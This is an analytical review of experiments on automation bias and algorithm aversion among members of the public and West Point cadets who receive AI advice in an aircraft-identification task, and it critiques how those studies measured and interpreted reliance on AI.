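# Experimental evidence on how national security decision-makers trust AI recommendations

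## What reliance on AI advice means and how experiments measure it

Armed forces now use software that sorts sensor data, picks out possible targets and recommends courses of action. The United States has the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other military data, and Ukraine has programs such as Delta, which pool battlefield reports. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders information in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*). These decision-support systems leave the decision with a person, so much of their effect depends on how that person treats the recommendation. In a crisis, do the people in charge follow AI recommendations too readily, too rarely, or about as often as they should?

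Researchers usually use the accuracy of AI advice to judge how much people should rely on it. Automation bias means relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice when the evidence favours following it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines both terms relative to this standard and tests for them among adults in nine countries. Calibrated reliance avoids both errors and means following advice only when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgment.

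Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a radar operator fires on a friendly aircraft because the system has labelled it hostile. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when an operator misses an incoming missile.

All of these terms describe behaviour, whereas stated trust is what people say about trusting AI, usually in a questionnaire. What people say can differ from what they do. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a flight simulation in which the cockpit display falsely indicated an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

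### The laboratory studies behind the two terms

Both concepts come from civilian psychology. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment on automation bias, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the numbers. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight trials, 100 events on the map or gauges required them to press a button. Half the students had a computerised aid that announced these events and recommended the response, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The experimenters had warned this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

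On the six silent events, the aided students missed 2.44 on average, or 41%, against 0.18, or 3%, for students who had only their instruments. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%. The experiment is famous for these errors, but the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Automation bias, in the sense of new errors, can therefore occur even when an aid improves overall performance. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how often it fails and how serious the failures are. The simulator counted every event equally, but in air defence or nuclear warning some errors are much more serious than others.

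The aided students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it announced events correctly 81% of the time, but the actual rate was 94%.

The simulator participants may have obeyed the wrong instructions because they looked at the gauges and discounted them, or because they never looked. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. Seventy students read that a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other, and they learned how reliable each source was. The preference for the computer disappeared. The average choice was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), and people mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the simulator errors came from a failure to check. Alberdi (2009) warns that a word like "over-reliance"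 can misdescribe why people err with computer support and so lead to the wrong remedy.

In another simulator study with 144 students, neither a second crew member nor a prompt to "verify" each instruction reduced commission errors. Explaining the two kinds of error before the flight lowered the average number of commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but left omission errors unchanged. The students were earning course credit, and a trained crew might benefit more from a second member. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that adding another person to a decision is a safeguard in itself.

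Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and forecast how well business students would do. Some made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, some saw a statistical model's forecasts and the true results, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus over ten further rounds. The model was the better choice in every condition, but people who had seen it perform, and therefore seen it err, were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

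The pattern held when the task changed to ranking American states by airline passengers, where human forecasters made nearly twice the model's error, and when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's instead of their own. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model do better. Even this group tended to be less likely to choose the model, although in one study the drop was not statistically significant. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested for this, while seeing a human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

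People who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasters, so this does not show a general dislike of machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) go further in *Algorithm appreciation*, arguing that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They describe the earlier evidence for mistrust as mixed, with some of the clearest cases in matters of taste such as books and jokes.

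The two laboratory traditions conflict less than their names suggest, because they tested people in different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true figure beside each of the model's errors, whereas Skitka's students had to notice the aid's errors themselves while doing a steering task. The first situation would probably produce aversion and the second complacency, and military users may face either. An experiment that never reveals whether the advice was right cannot reproduce the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

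### First answer, advice, final answer

Most recent work on AI advice uses a simpler procedure than the simulator. The subject answers a question, receives a recommendation from a decision aid (any source of advice in an experiment, human or AI), and then keeps or changes the answer. Because the first answer is recorded, the experimenter can see how the advice changed it. Kahn and colleagues use this design to compare cadets with the public. They randomise whether the aid is labelled as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, because people may defer to advice from any source, and only the difference between the labels shows whether they treat AI advice differently. They also randomise whether the recommendation is correct.

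The simplest measure is the switching rate, the share of trials in which a person changes the first answer after seeing advice. It is easy to compute and easy to misread. Suppose a person must decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile and is right 60% of the time. The aid is right 80% of the time, and the two make their errors independently. They disagree in two situations: the aid is right and the person wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, or the person is right and the aid wrong, with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. When they disagree, then, the aid is right with probability

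0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 73%.

The person should switch whenever the aid disagrees, which happens in 44% of all trials. Doing so would raise their accuracy from 60% to 80%. If the aid is right only half the time, then only the aid is right in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 of trials, and only the person is right in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The aid is then right in 40% of disagreements, so the person should never switch. A group that switched in a quarter of all trials would be using the good aid too little and the poor aid too much. The switching rate alone therefore cannot show whether people are biased toward or against an aid.

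Switching to the aid's answer improves accuracy, on average, when the aid is more accurate than the person. In a two-choice task this holds even if their errors are correlated, although the 73% would change. But this is an average over trials, and people see the aircraft more clearly on some trials than on others. Someone who sees the wings and tail clearly and is 95% sure on that trial should overrule an aid that is 80% accurate, because the aid would be right in only about 17% of such disagreements. Calibrated reliance requires deciding case by case, and a single switching rate for a whole sample cannot show whether people switched in the right cases.

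A better measure of automation bias is how often people end up with the aid's answer when that answer is wrong. A person whose first answer was already wrong will agree with a wrong aid without having relied on it, so the informative trials are those in which the first answer was right and the advice contradicted it. If half of the advice is wrong, dividing by all trials instead of only those with wrong advice halves the error rate, so two accounts of the same behaviour can look very different.

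To collect enough errors, an experimenter may make the aid wrong in half of the trials, as Kahn and colleagues do, while telling some subjects that it has been extensively tested. A subject who believes this and follows the aid is acting reasonably given what they know, but the error is still scored as automation bias. The problem is smaller when subjects could have checked for themselves, so Kahn and colleagues count errors only in the easier rounds, where the identifying features were visible.

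The same design measures the other concepts less well. It usually cannot measure omission errors, because subjects who get no advice get no chance to answer again. Subjects who refuse to switch to correct advice may distrust the algorithm or may simply be confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge both limits in their study.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can use a finer measure, the weight on advice:

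weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

An intelligence officer who puts the chance of an attack at 30%, sees an estimate of 70% from the aid and moves to 40% has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice and one means adopting it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate. Judging whether a weight is too high or too low requires a benchmark. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is V<sub>p</sub> / (V<sub>p</sub> + V<sub>a</sub>), where V<sub>p</sub> and V<sub>a</sub> are the variances of the person's and the aid's errors. If the two variances are equal, the best weight is 0.5. The officer's 0.25 would be right if the aid's error variance were three times the officer's own, and too low if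 it were less than that.

### Kinds of study and kinds of subject

Researchers have used three main formats to ask people about AI advice, and each records something slightly different. In a survey experiment, respondents randomly receive different versions of a scenario or task, for example the same warning of an attack from an AI system or from a human analyst. Randomisation lets researchers attribute differences in the answers to the version shown, and samples can run into the thousands. However, the setting is not very realistic, because respondents read a few paragraphs alone, with nothing at stake. Written scenarios can also miss a bias. In Skitka's, a bias that was strong in a busy simulator disappeared once the text set out both sources side by side.

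A conjoint experiment is a survey experiment that varies many features of an option at once. A respondent might rate a series of imaginary AI systems whose purpose, error rate and degree of human control vary at random, and the analyst estimates how much each feature affects the rating. This is an efficient way to learn what people say they want from such systems. It generally measures stated trust or support, because respondents receive no advice to act on or reject.

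In a wargame, people play roles in an unfolding crisis, often in teams, and their earlier moves affect what happens later. Wargames most closely resemble the setting in which leaders would receive AI advice, but they are slow and expensive to run. Because teammates influence one another, a team of six players provides closer to one independent observation than six.

Members of the public are the easiest participants to recruit, and they are a reasonable choice for some tasks. Horowitz and Kahn point out that relatively junior personnel, rather than elites in the White House, tell friendly from hostile aircraft, and they see no reason why ordinary adults should do it differently. That argument does not apply to a president weighing a retaliatory strike, and researchers disagree about how closely the public resembles elites in such decisions. Cadets have some military training and may one day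 command, but have not yet done so. Serving officers have experience with real orders and equipment. Civilian officials and foreign-policy experts know how governments handle crises, though many of them advise rather than decide. Leaders hardly ever take part in experiments.

### Why following advice is not the same as escalating

Escalation is a step that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict, from mobilisation to nuclear use. Trusting an AI system too much makes leaders more likely to escalate only if the system recommends escalation. If it advises waiting, or reports that an apparent attack is a false alarm, a leader with strong automation bias would be less likely to escalate. Discussions of AI in crises often overlook this and assume that leaders who trust the machine too much will escalate.

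Three military accidents show that both too much and too little reliance on automation can lead to the mistaken use of force. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of the Patriot air-defence missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn link these deaths partly to an organisational habit of leaving the system on its automated settings, which looks like too much reliance. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. The crew relied on the system too little, and would not have fired if they had followed it.

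People may also favour action regardless of which source recommends it. In another of Skitka's scenarios, 61 students supervised a nuclear power plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether a reactor was overheating. When the computer called for an emergency shutdown and the gauges showed nothing wrong, about two-thirds of choices followed the computer. When the gauges signalled trouble and the computer did not, about two-thirds followed the gauges. Averaged over both versions, the students had almost no preference for either source. They preferred to act, especially when inaction might release radiation. Shutting down a reactor is the cautious choice and is not equivalent to launching a strike, but the result still creates a problem for any crisis experiment in which the AI always recommends force. A player who strikes may be deferring to the AI or may have wanted to act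 anyway. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to give some players the same recommendation from a human adviser and others an AI recommendation to hold back.

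## Nine thousand adults identify aircraft with AI advice

Most experiments on automation bias have used small American samples, often of pilots, and few have involved a military task. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn gave a military task to 9,016 adults in nine countries. They released a preprint with detailed results in June 2023 and published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in March 2024.

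The study's best-known claim is that reliance on AI advice rises and then falls as people learn more about AI. It holds that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount. If this is right, a short introductory course on AI could make an air-defence crew more prone to automation bias. The data support the rise in reliance fairly well, but the later fall much less well.

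### The aircraft task

The countries were the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, with about 1,000 respondents in each. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they only covered urban adults. Horowitz and Kahn chose countries that had published a national AI strategy and that differed in region, political system and investment in AI.

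Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten real rounds followed, in which respondents had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In the first five, the features were only partly obscured. The last five were harder because one feature was completely hidden, so respondents could not confirm the answer from the picture.

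After giving a first answer, respondents received advice from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, who identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy. Respondents read either that this adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" for the task or that its testing and training were still going on. The wording was otherwise the same for human and AI advisers. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Respondents then saw their first answer again and could keep it or change it.

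The experiment combined two sources of advice, two descriptions and two levels of correctness to make eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, respondents read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final. Each respondent could face several conditions over the ten rounds, so the experiment compares the same people's behaviour under different kinds of advice, as well as the behaviour of different people.

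Horowitz and Kahn mention feedback only for the practice rounds, so respondents had little chance to see the adviser's mistakes and lose confidence in it.

### Four hypotheses and an index of AI background

Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses before running the study. They expected:

- people with the least AI background to be relatively averse to AI advice, people with a middling amount to rely on it too much, and people with the most to rely on it appropriately;
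- people who trust AI in general to rely more on an AI adviser;
- people to rely more on an adviser, human or AI, with more testing and training behind it;
- people who are confident in their own ability at the task to be less open to advice.

They define AI background as a person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They measured knowledge with two quiz questions, which Kahn and colleagues print in full. In one, respondents had to tick the true statements about AI, such as that machine learning is a type of it. In the other, they had to identify the types of AI, with "supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning" among the options. Familiarity meant exposure to the subject, which ranged from hearing about AI in the news or through friends to working in AI research. Experience covered programming, the use of everyday applications such as translation sites,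 search engines and digital assistants, and whether respondents recognised these applications as AI.

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and the index weights them as follows:

AI background = (1/5 × knowledge) + (2/5 × familiarity) + (2/5 × experience).

Someone who scores 0.5 on knowledge, 0.2 on familiarity and 0.3 on experience gets 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.30. Knowledge has the smallest weight because the quiz was too hard. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both questions fully right. Kahn and colleagues later gave the three components equal weights when they reused the index. The choice of weights probably matters little for the main result, since the three components produce similar curves when analysed separately.

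Most respondents scored low, with an average of 0.23, a median of about 0.20, and three-quarters below about 0.31. The preprint's summary table lists the highest score as 0.86, but its text lists 0.900. The questions date from 2022, when "experience" mostly meant things like film recommendations and photo tagging, so a high score then is not necessarily equivalent to daily work with a large language model now.

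### Testing, trust and practice

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Extensive testing raised this rate by 1.7 percentage points for the algorithm and 1.6 points for the human analyst. These effects are small, but Horowitz and Kahn can distinguish them from zero because each estimate uses about 40,000 rounds. Greater difficulty had about twice the effect, raising the rate by 3.5 points with AI advice and 4.1 points with human advice.

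When the adviser had been extensively tested, the human persuaded more people to switch than the algorithm did, but when testing was still under way, the algorithm persuaded more. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people tolerate error differently in humans and machines. A fully trained analyst inspires the most confidence, but an algorithm still being tested may seem safer than an analyst at the same stage.

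That is plausible, but the difference must be very small. The order can reverse only if testing matters more for the human than for the algorithm, and the regression estimates are nearly the same, at 1.6 points for the human and 1.7 for the algorithm. If anything, the difference is in the opposite direction. The reversal is worth testing again, but it would be unwise to base a theory of trust in machines on it.

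In another regression in the preprint, AI advice appears to raise switching by 4.5 points, but this is probably an artefact of including the control rounds, in which nobody could switch. The regression covers all 90,160 rounds in the experiment, and about 10,000 of them are control rounds. Suppose that people switched 23% of the time with either adviser, and that the control rounds count as "did not switch". Human advice makes up four-fifths of the rounds without AI advice and the control makes up the rest, so the switching rate across those rounds would be 0.8 × 23% = 18.4%. AI advice would then appear to raise switching by 4.6 points even though the type of adviser made no difference. Taken together, the results give little reason to think that these respondents treated an algorithm's advice very differently from an analyst's.

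Horowitz and Kahn measured trust with seven statements about AI. Respondents were fairly positive, with 73% agreeing that AI has many beneficial applications and about 46% that it is on balance more accurate than humans. But 43% also called it dangerous and 36% sinister. Extensive testing of the algorithm substantially raised switching among people with above-average trust but made little difference among those with below-average trust. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people consider a system's test record only once they accept the technology in general. This would be discouraging for a military that hopes to win over sceptical operators by publishing test results.

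The evidence that trust itself increases reliance is weaker than Horowitz and Kahn's text implies. The coefficient on attitudes to AI is negative in all four regressions that include AI background. It is significant at the 5% level in one (−0.349, in the model for familiarity) and at the 10% level in another. If a higher score means a warmer attitude, people who liked AI were, if anything, less likely to switch than otherwise similar people who did not. They do not explain why the coefficient is negative. The scale may run in the opposite direction in these models, or trust may overlap so much with background that the regression cannot separate their effects.

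*Bias in the Loop*, a paper in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, did find a strong role for attitudes in a different experiment. When people reviewed AI-generated suggestions, their prior attitude to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic factor. Sceptics caught more of the AI's errors than enthusiasts, who accepted more incorrect suggestions. But that experiment counted mistakes, while the regressions in the aircraft study count every change of answer. Trust could lead people to accept bad advice without raising their overall switching rate much.

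People who got every practice round wrong later switched their answers in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got all five right. The best performers also responded to how the algorithm was described, switching about 20% of the time when it had been tested and 16% when it was still in testing. When the advice came from a well-tested human analyst instead, people switched about 24% of the time, however well they had done in practice.

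Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score as a measure of self-confidence. The score measures performance, but it is a reasonable proxy because respondents had just seen their results, and the large role of luck makes it a better one. The average score was 2.65 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.21, while coin-flipping would give an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. If the rounds were independent, chance accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variation in scores. Two people of equal skill therefore often received quite different feedback, almost as if the experimenters had assigned it at random. This makes it more likely that the feedback itself, and the confidence it gave people, affected how they treated the advice.

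### The rise and fall with AI background

To test the main hypothesis, Horowitz and Kahn took the rounds with AI advice and fitted a logit model, the usual regression for an outcome that either happens or does not. With *B* for the AI background index, the relevant part is

log-odds of switching = 1.289*B* − 1.547*B*² + other terms.

The positive first term makes switching rise with background, and the negative squared term bends the curve downward. The standard errors are 0.483 and 0.653, so both coefficients are significant at the 5% level. The other terms include age, gender, education, political ideology, practice score, attitude to AI, round difficulty and country. Horowitz and Kahn held these at their averages and calculated the probability of switching at different levels of background. They did the same for each component of the index.

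| Measure | Lowest value | Peak | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four curves rise and then fall, which Horowitz and Kahn take as strong support for the hypothesis. But under the hypothesis, people with the most background should also rely on AI more than the averse beginners and less than the overconfident middle group. Only the familiarity curve fits, ending at 22%, between the beginners' 19% and the middle group's 29%. On the overall index, the experts' predicted rate is 16%, below the beginners' 20%. If 20% is a sign of aversion, it is hard to see why 16% should count as appropriate reliance rather than greater aversion.

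### How few people are on the falling side

The reported coefficients also show where the curve turns. A curve of this form peaks where *B* equals the first coefficient divided by twice the size of the second:

1.289 / (2 × 1.547) = 0.42.

Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so for most of the sample the fitted curve only rises. Horowitz and Kahn report a switching rate of 20% at zero on the index, and from that starting point the same equation gives the rate at other points.

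| AI background | Position in the sample | Predicted switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no background | 20.0% |
| 0.20 | median | 23.3% |
| 0.31 | third quartile | 24.3% |
| 0.42 | peak of the curve | 24.6% |
| 0.53 | two standard deviations above average | 24.3% |
| 0.86 | highest score in the summary table | 19.4% |
| 1.00 | top of the scale | 16.2% |

The 16% in the preprint matches an index value of 1.0, which no respondent reached. The predicted switching rate is about 19% at the highest observed score, whether that is 0.86 or the 0.900 given in the text. The model therefore predicts that the most knowledgeable respondent would switch about as often as someone with no AI background. Horowitz and Kahn's nine-point drop from the peak shrinks to about five points, and most of that occurs above 0.53, where there were probably very few respondents.

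A significant squared term shows that the relationship is curved, but it doesn't establish that switching declines at the far end. If switching rose quickly and then levelled off, a quadratic model could still produce a significant negative coefficient and show a decline, because a quadratic cannot plateau. A better test would estimate a separate slope for respondents above the peak and report how many there were. On the knowledge component, 25 people reached the top score by getting both questions right, and together they would have received AI advice in only about 110 rounds.

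The simple averages support Horowitz and Kahn's argument better. When they plot the switching rate against AI background without controls, it peaks at a score of roughly 0.2, near the average, then declines and levels off above about 0.31. If that is the true shape, a large part of the sample scores above the peak. But the regression puts the peak at about twice that score, so the two analyses differ on who relies on AI the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the difference to the control variables, the adjustment for country and the clustering of standard errors. The first two could move the peak, but clustering changes only the estimated uncertainty.

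The regression also uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, apparently because it excludes respondents who lacked an answer on political ideology or attitudes to AI. People who answer "don't know" to statements about AI probably know less about it than average, so the regression may omit some of the beginners whose aversion it is meant to detect.

Going from no AI background to the level at which switching peaks adds about five percentage points to the switching rate, slightly more than a harder round does. The model as a whole explains very little of why some people switched and others did not. Its pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit on which zero means no explanatory power, is 0.007. A military could not use a person's AI background to predict with any confidence how they would treat a recommendation.

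### The Dunning–Kruger interpretation

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability. They draw on work by Sanchez and Dunning on the "beginner's bubble", in which a little learning makes people overconfident and further learning reduces their overconfidence. By this account, someone who has used a few AI applications and read some news about AI would overrate AI systems, and would recognize their limits only after learning more.

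Horowitz and Kahn observed that people in the middle of the index changed their answers somewhat more often, and there are several possible reasons for that. The experiment did not measure overconfidence. The quiz tested what people knew about AI, but measuring overconfidence would also have required asking them how well they thought they understood AI, or how accurate they thought the algorithm was, and comparing the answers with the facts.

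How overconfidence affects reliance on AI also depends on what people are overconfident about. Horowitz and Kahn are concerned with people who overestimate their understanding of AI and so trust it too much. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) also discusses the Dunning–Kruger effect but predicts the opposite: people who overestimate their own ability at a task rely too little on AI, because they think they can do better alone. Both may happen, even in the same person, in which case we cannot predict from the Dunning–Kruger effect alone whether reliance will be high or low. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) questions the metaphor more generally, arguing that AI tools separate things the Dunning–Kruger framework treats as closely linked, such as how well people perform and how well they judge their own performance. It draws mainly on law-school admission questions, mathematics tutoring and surveys of office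 workers, so it too offers little evidence about military tasks.

Horowitz and Kahn could randomly assign the adviser but not participants' AI background. People who know more about AI differ from others in many ways, and the regression adjusts for only some of those differences. Interest in technology, income, general test-taking ability and effort on the online survey could all affect both the index and the switching rate.

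Careless respondents could produce the hump even if AI background had no effect on switching. Someone who clicks at random will change about half of their answers, and will also tick only some of the boxes about AI and so get a middling background score. If careful people switched 20% of the time at every level of background, one careless respondent in six among the middle scorers would raise the average there to 25%. Nothing in the results shows that this happened, but practice scores were so close to chance that an analysis of attention or response times should check for it.

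### Whether people switched in the right cases

Horowitz and Kahn use words like "averse" and "over-reliant" to describe different switching rates, but these rates don't separate correct changes from mistaken ones. More recent research often makes that distinction. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), for instance, counts separately how often people follow incorrect advice and how often they fail to follow correct advice. The aircraft experiment is well suited to the same analysis because its advice was right or wrong at random.

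The low practice scores make it especially hard to say how much switching was right. The average respondent identified 53% of aircraft correctly with unlimited time and a clear picture. If this person believed the adviser was right 70% of the time, a reasonable belief about a system that had undergone "extensive testing", the best policy would be to switch whenever the adviser disagreed, unless the picture was very clear. Because the advice was right half the time, it disagreed with the first answer in about half of all rounds. A switching rate of 23% therefore means that people followed the adviser in at most 46% of those disagreements. Even at the peak of the curve, where the rate was 25%, they rejected the advice about half the time. Given what the experimenters had told them, many respondents may have relied on the advice too little.

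Given the adviser's true accuracy, participants should have switched less, but switching barely reduced their accuracy. If a person who is right 53% of the time disagrees with advice that is right 50% of the time, switching lowers their chance of being right from 53% to 47%. An experiment in which people are close to guessing can show whether they defer, but it can't easily show that deferring was a mistake.

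Horowitz and Kahn give some evidence on accuracy in their appendix. They scored a switch from a wrong first answer to correct advice as 100, and a switch from a right first answer to wrong advice as 0. They compared average scores by AI background, separately for people who got at least three out of five right in practice and people who got fewer. Among those who got fewer than three right, the average rose from about 50% at the lowest levels of AI background to nearly 70% at the highest.

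This is the best evidence in the study that people with more background use AI advice better. Switching blindly would give a score of about 50%, because the average person's first answer was wrong about half the time. A score near 70% suggests that people were recognizing the better advice, perhaps by looking at the aircraft again. However, few people can have had both a high AI background and a poor practice score, so the top figure may be based on a very small group. The score also excludes cases where people kept their first answer. Someone who accepted one correct recommendation and rejected four others would score 100%, despite making four errors under the definition of algorithm aversion.

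Kahn and colleagues published the only reanalysis that bears directly on the curve, comparing part of the 2022 sample with West Point cadets. They examined who followed the AI's wrong advice in the easier rounds. Across 870 such rounds, with cadets and members of the public pooled, AI background made no detectable difference (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116), and neither did trust in AI. Following wrong advice is a better measure of automation bias than the switching rate. But the model has no squared term, so it could easily miss a curve that rises and then falls, and the public part of the sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The result neither confirms nor contradicts the original claim. No independent team seems to have repeated the nine-country experiment.

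### The case for asking the public

Horowitz and Kahn give several reasons for sampling the public besides their argument that junior operators would do this task much as ordinary adults do. They write that the public is often a good proxy for elites when theory gives no reason for the two to differ. They argue that elites have not had decades of experience with AI in foreign policy to develop their own habits of judgment. They also cite research in which experts' decisions were little better than the public's. Finally, elite samples in nine countries would have been hard to recruit and harder to compare, since each country's elite has its own peculiarities.

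There is a good practical argument for studying ordinary adults, since nobody could have recruited 9,000 air-defence operators in nine countries, least of all in Russia and China. A large and varied sample is also an advantage if the aim is to learn whether the word "algorithm" changes how people treat advice.

The claim that operators would behave like the public is less convincing, mainly because operators train for the job. An operator who can reliably tell aircraft apart is better able to recognize a wrong recommendation than a respondent who is nearly guessing. Practice performance affected switching in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, which is a reason to expect trained people to defer less. But training with a particular system might lead crews to defer more, if they learn that it is nearly always right.

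The experiment measured how much people rely on AI advice, which is only indirect evidence of whether leaders would escalate a crisis. Respondents labelled an aircraft as friendly or enemy, but they did not decide whether to shoot it down and faced no consequences for being wrong. Such mistakes can start or widen a conflict, as the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 shows, but much depends on their direction. Changing "friendly" to "enemy" on bad advice might lead someone to fire on an airliner or an ally, while the opposite change might let an attack through. Horowitz and Kahn count both changes the same way and do not report whether people were more willing to accept advice that an aircraft was hostile than advice that it was friendly.

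## West Point cadets take the same aircraft test

The nine-country survey left open whether people with military training treat AI advice differently from other adults. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with young, university-educated people from the 2022 survey. They released the results as a preprint in spring 2026.

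The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the comparison group. The preprint suggests that military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, is the reason. The difference is probably real, but the evidence that education caused it is weak, mainly because the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. The two groups also appeared equally averse to the algorithm, but this finding probably comes from how the researchers counted.

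### The two groups and the three hypotheses

All the cadets were taking the introductory international relations course, which is required for every cadet at the academy, so the sample was not limited to one field of study. The course director emailed 529 of them and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. Of these, 236 (44.6%) completed the survey, in a median time of 12 minutes. The comparison group was the 702 people in the nine-country sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

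Matching the groups on age and education left other differences. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the public group. About 59% of cadets had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36% of the public group. The cadets attended an American academy, while the public group came from nine countries. Cadets also knew more about AI, with an average AI background score of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public group. Thirty-three of the 236 cadets got both quiz questions right, compared with 25 people in the whole 2022 sample of 9,016.

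Kahn and colleagues set out two opposing hypotheses about automation bias. The first was that cadets would show more of it than the public. Officers on a fast, automated battlefield may feel pressure to delegate decisions, may turn to machines because they know their own limits, and may lack the technical knowledge to see where an AI system fails. The second was that cadets would show less, because West Point teaches all of them about military technology and AI and they expect to use such systems in combat. A third hypothesis was that cadets would show less algorithm aversion in either case, since military training encourages people to use decision-support systems.

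The experiment was a weak test of the first hypothesis. The pressures that might make an officer defer to a machine come from combat, but the cadets were answering an online survey for a few bonus points. Automation bias could be rare in that setting and still be common in battle.

### How often each group followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the easier rounds in which a person switched to the AI's wrong answer. Cadets did this 20 times and members of the public 143 times, which they report as 3.9% and 9.0% of trials. In a regression that adjusts for several differences between the groups, the error rates are 8.3% and 18.2%. The two pairs of percentages differ because they use different denominators.

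Each person answered five easier rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice. The 236 cadets should have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the 702 members of the public about 1,560. The published totals, 516 and 1,592, are close to these estimates, so they evidently include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI was right and the error was impossible. The AI was wrong in about half of the rounds, so the error rate when its advice was wrong is roughly double the published rate.

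The gap grows further when counting only rounds in which the first answer was right, because the public gave wrong first answers more often. During practice, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If each group was equally accurate in the easier rounds, the public would have started with the right answer in only about 414 of their 796 rounds with wrong advice, and abandoned it in about a third of those 414.

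| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimate) | 10% | 35% |

The last row is the closest measure of automation bias but also the least certain, because the real rounds, unlike the practice rounds, had time limits and partly hidden features.

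The cadets made only 20 errors, so the size of the gap between their error rate and the public's is uncertain. The regression's 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the cadets' true error rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to four-fifths of the public's.

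### The figures for algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. They treat this as evidence against their third hypothesis and conclude that whatever helped cadets resist wrong advice did not make them more likely to accept correct advice. They also conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

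These percentages are too high for all of the rounds to be rejections of correct advice. A person can reject a correct recommendation only if their first answer was wrong. If half of the AI's recommendations were right, cadets received correct advice in about 258 easier rounds, and the preprint counts 229 of those rounds as aversion. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong at least 89% of the time, but the same cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. For the public, the preprint counts 718 of about 796 such rounds as aversion, or 90%.

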